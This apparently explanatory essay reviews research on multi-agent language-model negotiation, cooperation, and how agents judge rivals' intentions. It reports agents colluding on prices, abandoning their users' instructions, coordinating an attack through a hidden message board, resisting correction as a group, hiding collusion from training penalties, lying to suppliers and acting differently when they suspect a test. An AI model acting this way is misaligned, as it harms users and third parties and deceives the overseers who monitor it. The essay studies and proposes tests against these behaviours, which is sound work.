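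Each method required an agent to reveal the settings it proposed, but not its objective or its private limits. Direct negotiation still reveals the most, because a rival sees every offer and the reasons for it, and can work out which settings the agent is most willing to give up. A mediator also learns these things but can keep them from the other side. The formula needs only numbers. Agents may also have to trust a mediator's judgement. *CoopEval* (2026) reduces that need by using mediators whose complete plan is public in advance. Its agents propose these plans and vote on which one to use.

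An agent can exploit the formula by exaggerating its opening position. In the battery example, suppose the first agent opens at 0.6 when it really wants 0.3. The first compromise is then 0.15. If the agent moves to 0.3, this counts as a concession and its weight rises to 3. The compromise stays at 0.15 instead of 0, although the agent has given up nothing it wanted. The grid agents had instructions to open with their true preferences, so they didn't expose this weakness.

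They were also under pressure to agree, because the cost agent's instructions included a warning that it would be ignored in future if there was no deal within ten rounds. Compromise was possible because a battery can run at an intermediate level. A choice between Rust and Go for a backend has no midpoint, so a fixed procedure would have to set an order or a priority. Taking turns raised the success rate of the coding agents in the first table from 16% to 54% at almost the same cost, but it would be very slow with hundreds of agents.

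### Greedy and malicious negotiators

In an early study, *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate over a building project, each with secret scores for the options. A deal needed the support of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder. Groups of GPT-4 agents reached a deal in 81% of games when all were willing to compromise, 57% when one was greedy and didn't want a fair deal, and 27% when the greedy agent was the proposer.

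The researchers also told one agent to sabotage the talks by isolating another party. The talks succeeded 63% of the time when the saboteur chose its own victim and 58% when the researchers named one. When the saboteur chose, the other agents often sided with the majority against it. The sabotage worked better with a named victim, especially if the saboteur shared the preferences of the proposer and the funder, because the three then formed a powerful coalition.

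Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the study with other models and found that a difficult party doesn't always prevent a deal. With one greedy party, GPT-4o mini's success rose from 55% to 80% (from 11 to 16 games out of 20), though the difference could be due to chance. But the greedy agent still did better for itself, and the saboteur's victim still did worse. A group can therefore reach agreement more often while one member is being exploited, so the rate of agreement is a poor measure of whether a settlement is fair.

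### Agreement at other people's expense

Agents that settle among themselves can also harm people outside the negotiation. The losers of the performance contest gave up their users' instructions, and the sellers in the pricing game agreed to charge buyers more. Agents may also replace their own aims with a group's. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on a security evaluation, coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face through a hidden message board. One reasoned that it should continue because its peers were continuing. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent made them more willing to defer to others.

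The usual reply is that a person, or a rule fixed in advance, should decide whose task goes ahead. Meanwhile, the agents can agree to pause, restore each other's access and establish the facts. The losing agent then stops because someone with authority has said so, and its user finds out. Agents can still settle a good deal on their own. In 15% of the conversations in which Mediratta and colleagues gave agents each other's task, one agent withdrew and the other did both jobs, which need not leave either user worse off.

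This is a good answer to the problem of abandoned instructions, but it depends on the person getting an honest account. Agents that have already made a bargain might present it as the only sensible option, and a busy project owner might approve it. Checking that each agent accepts correction individually is not enough either. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that such agents can still resist correction as a group.

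The reply is much weaker against collusion. The agents in the pricing game had no conflict to refer to anyone, and their owners would have profited from the higher prices. Protecting the buyers would require an outside party, such as a regulator with access to the agents' messages. Even that might not be enough, since the agents matched prices to the penny without exchanging any messages. Another language model could penalise collusion during training, but Anderson warns that agents that still profit from colluding may learn to hide it.

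## Building the modelling into language-model agents

A developer who wants a real Rust agent to think about its rivals can change its instructions, the software around the model, or the model itself. Changing the instructions is easiest, since it may take only a sentence or two.

### Telling agents to think about one another

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested such an instruction with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and they succeed when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't talk, see one another's guesses or find out how many players there are.

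Suppose the target is 57. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all respond by guessing 6, the total is 60, which is too high, and they may go back and forth indefinitely. Seven guesses of 6 and three of 5 would reach 57, but that requires agents with the same information to behave differently.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with an occupation, a personality and values. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do and how their own actions might affect the group.

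Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the instruction changed how the agents played. With it, they differed more consistently from one another, and the guesses of any three agents helped to predict the group's next error, which they did not do in the other conditions. Riedl also tested whether the instruction improved success indirectly, by improving coordination. The evidence for this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

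Four other models played the same game.

| Model | Rules only | Persona | Persona and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Comparing the last two columns is fairest because both include personas. Adding the instruction raised one model's success by two points and lowered the success of the other three. Each figure is based on only about 100 groups, so this is weak evidence that the instruction does harm, but it does not support the idea that the instruction helps.

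Qwen3 also had trouble finishing its reasoning. When a guess of 8 had been too low and 9 too high, some of its agents kept rereading the rules for a number in between, not realising that the other players had also changed their guesses. Other agents realised this but couldn't work out what those players had done, and kept reasoning in circles. Riedl reduced the problem by adding an instruction to repeat the last guess after reconsidering more than once. The Rust agent would need a similar default, such as leaving a message and pausing, for when it can't decide what its rival wants.

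### Coaching an agent before each turn

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more help than a single instruction. Each of its 160 workplace scenarios involves three to five agents, who hold some facts they may announce, some they may share only in private messages, and some they must keep secret. In one, a human-resources agent plans layoffs with a manager and a finance agent, but can't reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave.

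The researchers compared four set-ups. The basic agent received only its task and the rules about sharing. A second agent went through a privacy checklist before each message, which covered what it still needed, which channel to use and whether it was about to leak something. A third had a coach, a separate call to the same model that read the conversation and wrote a note about what the other agents knew and wanted, and what they thought of the agent being coached. The fourth kept a record of the other agents' beliefs and goals and updated it as messages arrived.

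For GPT-4o, coaching cut the rate of critical privacy violations from 9.2% to 1.9%, according to the results table (the abstract gives 9.9% and 2.2%). The checklist cut it only to 8.8%, so considering the other agents seems to have helped. This didn't hold for every model.

| Privacy violations | Basic | Checklist | Coach | Belief record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
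| GPT-5 Nano | 10.6% | 7.0% | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 8.1% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3% | 17.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.5% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The coach did better than the checklist on three models and worse on the other three, including GPT-5. The coach and the belief record also required an extra call to the model on every turn, so some of their benefit may come simply from more reasoning, whatever its subject. Testing a coach that writes notes about something other than the agents' minds would help settle this.

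An agent can protect every secret by saying nothing, so YS and colleagues also calculated an overall score from 0 to 1. It combines privacy with how well and how quickly agents shared what they should and asked the right colleague for what they lacked. The coach and the belief record both scored higher than the basic agent and the checklist for all six models. The belief record raised GPT-4o's score from 0.15 to 0.40, and the coach raised GPT-5's from 0.53 to 0.62, the highest in the study.

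Agents were weakest at asking questions. No combination of model and method scored above 0.32 on this skill, and agents learned little more after the fourth of about 18 rounds. This is discouraging for the Rust agent, whose best way to find out what the TypeScript agent wants is to ask. Even if a coach describes the rival's likely goal very well, the agent might still fail to ask about it.

The scenarios also gave each group a shared goal. The agents were given hints to probe for one another's secrets, but none was instructed to make another fail.

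### Checking guesses about a partner

A coach's note can be wrong, and the method doesn't check it against later events. Hypothetical Minds, a system that Cross and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds such a check. Its language model proposes several descriptions of a partner's strategy and uses each to predict the partner's next move. A description's score rises when its prediction is correct and falls when it is wrong. If no description scores high enough, the model writes new ones that take the failures into account. Cross and colleagues reported better results than earlier agents across a range of cooperative and competitive games, and found that testing and revising the descriptions contributed to the improvement.

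Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had less success with simpler components. Three agents had to supply a simulated city with food, medicine and security, and a district's health fell when any of these ran short. Each run included one, both or neither of two steps. In one step, each agent wrote down, before acting, what it expected the others to do. In the other, each agent wrote down its beliefs about the city, which a logic program checked for contradictions.

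Having the models write about the other agents had no consistent effect. GPT-4o kept the city healthy in every set-up, which left little to improve. Stronger models sometimes coordinated better, while weaker ones often made wrong predictions about their partners and acted on them. Model size doesn't fully explain the results, because the small Llama 3.1 8B did best when it considered the other agents without the logic check. The five models, which also included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old.

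The logic program would not help much with hostile attribution either. "The TypeScript agent wants my migration to fail" is consistent with three overwrites, so a check for contradictions would not reject it.

### Making agents test their peers

An agent may also settle on an opinion too early and stop collecting evidence. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, which the agent could learn only from the results. GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small Qwen2.5 7B all tended to choose a favourite within a few questions and send it nearly all the rest. Often the favourite was the worse peer, and the agent never found out because it had stopped asking the other one.

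A belief that a rival is hostile can persist in the same way. If the Rust agent locks the TypeScript agent out after the first overwrite, it will never see how that agent would have answered a message.

Statisticians have a standard remedy called the upper confidence bound, which gives a bonus to whatever the agent has tried least. A common version scores each peer as

success rate + √(2 ln t / n),

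where t is the number of questions so far and n is how many of them went to that peer. Suppose that after 20 questions, peer A has answered 11 of 18 correctly and peer B has answered both of its two wrongly. A scores 0.61 + 0.58 = 1.19, and B scores 0 + 1.73 = 1.73. The next question therefore goes to B, because two failures are too few to condemn it.

Choi and colleagues gave this formula to Qwen2.5 7B, which had two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. Without the formula, the model ended up favouring the worse peer in 50% of runs. This fell to 23.3% with the formula in its instructions, and to zero with a calculator that worked out the scores. The model used the scores sensibly when they were supplied, but could not compute them reliably itself.

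The full method, MACE, applies the idea to larger groups. It estimates how useful each peer would be from its past record, how much its latest answer differs from the agent's own, and how unusual that answer is in the group. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty. In one test, ten agents each held one of ten passages, only two of which contained the evidence for the answer. After five rounds of consultation, 31.3% of the agents' answers were exactly right with MACE, compared with 27.3% when they consulted peers at random. When the agents chose peers themselves, after being told to balance trying new peers against relying on good ones, the figure was 22.6%.

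The researchers then switched off MACE's learning and used new questions. MACE scored 26.9%, random choice 23.8% and the agents' own choices 24.3%. MACE still did slightly better, but the agents' own choices were no longer worse than random.

MACE explores what peers know rather than what they want. It also gets a mark for each answer, whereas nobody tells the Rust agent whether it judged a rival correctly. A version for rivals would need to explore with harmless probes, such as asking a question or creating a test file. The bonus for uncertainty must not extend to every untried action, because a harmful one, such as a lockout, would also be informative.

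### What an agent learns from its training partners

Training could make an agent consider other minds without a prompt or an extra component. One approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earned the most reward. YS and colleagues cite Social-R1, a 2026 method that rewards how a model reasons about social situations as well as what it concludes. Training of this kind can make a model better at explaining a rival's behaviour, but it doesn't by itself make the model leave the rival's work alone.

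Training among other agents can teach behaviour as well, and varied partners give an agent practice in telling one kind from another. They also teach it how common each kind is. Let q be the share of training rivals that are hostile, and let L be how many times likelier the evidence is from a hostile agent than from one with a rival task. With F and M again standing for the costs of a false alarm and a miss, an agent trained to minimise these costs learns to treat a rival as hostile when

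L > (1 − q)F / (qM).

If half of the agent's rivals in training were saboteurs and both errors are equally bad, this threshold is 1, so the slightest evidence of hostility is enough. If only one rival in a hundred is hostile after release, the threshold should be 99. An agent that still used the threshold from training could weigh evidence very well and yet attack many innocent colleagues. Developers could reduce the problem by varying the share of saboteurs during training and telling the agent the share each time.

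Anderson expects that if developers reward agents for their individual contributions to a shared task, the agents will have an incentive to exaggerate those contributions, or to hide their work so that others can't take the credit. An agent that hides its work for this reason is harder to tell from a saboteur.

### The side effect in Vending-Bench Arena

Training against adversaries has had one well-known side effect. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. A summary page titled *Andon Labs* quotes Claude Mythos Preview's instructions, which included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents.

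According to Anderson, Claude's threats, cartels and refusals to pay refunds disappeared after Anthropic left both its adversarial training and its business training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Because both were removed at once, it's unclear from this comparison which one was responsible, and successive models also differ in other ways.

"Disappeared" may also be too strong. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other business simulations in which Opus 4.8 formed price-fixing cartels in 4 of 12 runs, and the later Fable 5 did so in 9 of 12. With so few runs, the difference between the two models could be due to chance, but the four cartels show that Opus 4.8 still colluded in some runs.

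Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that, after the change, the model did somewhat worse in adversarial situations and against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads. He thinks the missing training is the likely reason. The problem later returned. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record in the vending simulation while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

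The cartels are evidence against the idea that the training had made Claude see all its competitors as enemies, because an agent enters a price agreement only if it expects the others to keep to it, at least for a while. Fable 5 also planned to turn one competitor into a customer that depended on it for supplies, which required the competitor to stay in business. This behaviour looks more like harm done for profit than harm done out of hostility or a mistaken belief that rivals were hostile. Better judgement of rivals' motives would probably not have prevented it.

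### Scoring what agents expect of each other

Developers also need to notice when a deployed agent is misreading others. In 2025 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, suggested having agents state what they expect other agents to do and comparing these predictions with what happens. An agent whose predictions keep failing probably has a poor model of the other agents, and its operator can step in before it acts on that model when more is at stake.

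A common way to score a forecast is to take the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the Rust agent gives a 90% chance that the TypeScript agent will overwrite its program, the score is 0.01 if the TypeScript agent does so and 0.81 if it doesn't. On average, an agent gets its best score by stating the probability it actually believes.

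The operator has to choose events that saboteurs and rivals cause at different rates. In the earlier invented example, overwrites don't distinguish the two, so an agent that mistakes a rival for a saboteur will still predict overwrites as well as any other agent. Deletion of the unused scratch branch is more informative, because a hostile agent deletes it half the time and a rival only 2% of the time. An agent convinced that all its competitors are hostile would always predict a 50% chance of deletion, and one convinced that none are would always predict 2%.

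| Average score over many episodes | Always says 50% | Always says 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Every rival has its own task | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Every rival is hostile | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The pattern can show up even if neither agent mentions hostility. But an agent that provokes its rivals can still score well by correctly predicting that they will attack, as the models that kept defecting against tit-for-tat did. The operator should therefore ask the agent for separate forecasts, such as what the rival will do if the agent sends a message and what it will do if the agent locks the rival out. Each episode tests only one of these forecasts, so checking both takes many episodes.

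### A test for hostile attribution

Forecasts from live work can't establish what the other agent wanted, because it's possible that nobody knows. In an experiment, researchers can choose that agent's goal in advance. Several of the experiments described so far have some of the features needed to test whether agents can tell conflicting goals from hostility. Anthropic's migrating agents had conflicting tasks, but none had instructions to sabotage. MuMA-ToM includes deliberate hindering, but the models only answer questions about it and don't have to act. ClashBench measures how agents act, but their actions conflict with running programs rather than with another agent that might respond.

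A fuller test would pair two kinds of episode. In the first, the other agent's instruction is to move the backend to TypeScript. In the second, its instruction is to make the Rust migration fail. Both would begin by replaying the same recorded actions, which overwrite the Rust program three times, at the same moments and from the same account. The researchers would then ask the Rust agent how likely it thinks the other agent is to be hostile. Since the evidence is identical, its average answer should be the same in both kinds of episode. That average would show how suspicious the Rust agent is by default.

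After that, the live agents take over and the evidence begins to differ. For instance, one might stop when it learns of the conflict, while the other deletes the scratch branch. The researchers record both what the Rust agent now believes and what it does, because an agent's actions can fail to match its beliefs. An agent might call its rival harmless and lock it out anyway, or suspect sabotage and only make a backup.

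Both errors have to count. If researchers report only how many saboteurs an agent catches, it can get a perfect score by locking everybody out. Psychologists separate the ability to tell two cases apart from the readiness to say "yes" with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. These invented results show how it works:

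| Agent | Saboteurs locked out | Harmless rivals locked out | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 15% | 1.0 |
| With a warning about saboteurs | 90% | 60% | 1.0 |
| With better inference | 90% | 15% | 2.3 |

The warning nearly doubles the number of saboteurs the agent catches, but d′, which measures how well it distinguishes saboteurs from innocent rivals, doesn't change, because the agent has only become more suspicious of everyone. The agent with better inference catches just as many saboteurs without accusing more innocent rivals.

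Such a test is feasible. Researchers would need about 140 episodes with harmless rivals for each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false alarms from 15% to 5%, which is not many more than the 120 episodes Anthropic ran per model. They should also include some episodes in which an ordinary fault removes the program, and some in which the rival runs on a different company's model.

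The agents must also find the situation believable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model sometimes reasoned about what punishment the simulation might contain. The model turned down one price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks fear of the consequences explains such refusals better than ethics does. A Rust agent that suspects it is being tested might spare its rival for the same reason, and behave differently on a real server.

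Developers publish little that could substitute for such a test. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent evaluations in the documents released with new models are Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

### Rare saboteurs and identical colleagues

An agent that does well on this test could still do badly in real use, because real saboteurs may be rare. The agent with better inference in the table above locks out 90% of saboteurs and 15% of harmless rivals. If half of its rivals are saboteurs, as in the test, 86% of the agents it locks out are saboteurs. If one rival in ten is a saboteur, the figure falls to 40%, and if one in a thousand is, it falls to 0.6%.

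Incident reports don't show what share of conflicts are hostile, because they describe conflicts that caused damage and leave out those that ended quietly. The share will also vary by setting. Agents on a company's internal server mostly have legitimate tasks, while an agent that trades with strangers should expect more hostility. Until developers have better figures, they can limit the harm from mistaking an innocent rival for a hostile one by designing the agent to respond at first in ways an innocent rival would hardly notice.

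The Rust agent can often understand a copy of itself by asking what would have made it act the same way. If it uses this method on an agent from another company, it may expect that agent to share its habits and treat any difference as a sign of bad intent.

Copies can also be too similar to correct one another. Riedl's agents had this problem in the guessing game, where they could succeed only by behaving differently from one another. In his preliminary runs, the odds of success rose by about half when he raised the models' randomness setting from 0, its minimum, to 1. Anderson points out that something in a shared environment that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others too. If three copies all misread a backup script as an attack, their agreement may look like confirmation even though they have all made the same mistake. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different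 model, ideally from a different family.

### Long memories and better lies

A conflict can last for hours, and an agent has to remember what it has learned about its rivals. The coach that YS and colleagues built rereads the whole conversation on every turn. Their conversations last about 33 turns, so if each turn adds one message, the coach reads a total of 561 messages. Over 1,000 turns it would read 500,500. An agent using the belief record reads each message only once, so over 1,000 turns it would read 1,000 messages plus its own notes.

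This saving makes misjudgments harder to discover, because the agent may have a record that "the TypeScript agent is hostile" but no longer have the messages behind that conclusion in view. The coach starts afresh each turn, so it has a chance to notice such a mistake. As a compromise, an agent could store events separately from its interpretations of them, and a fresh copy of the model could review the interpretations from time to time. An event such as "The program disappeared at 14:10" will still be true if the agent later learns about the migration.

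Information that helps an agent understand a rival can also help it deceive that rival. The coach's notes include what the other agents think of the agent it advises, which is what a liar needs to know. Fable 5 told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, when no such quote existed. The lie could work only because the supplier cared about the other quotes and could not see them. Developers testing a new coach or belief record should count both the agent's false alarms and its false statements to rivals, with and without the addition.
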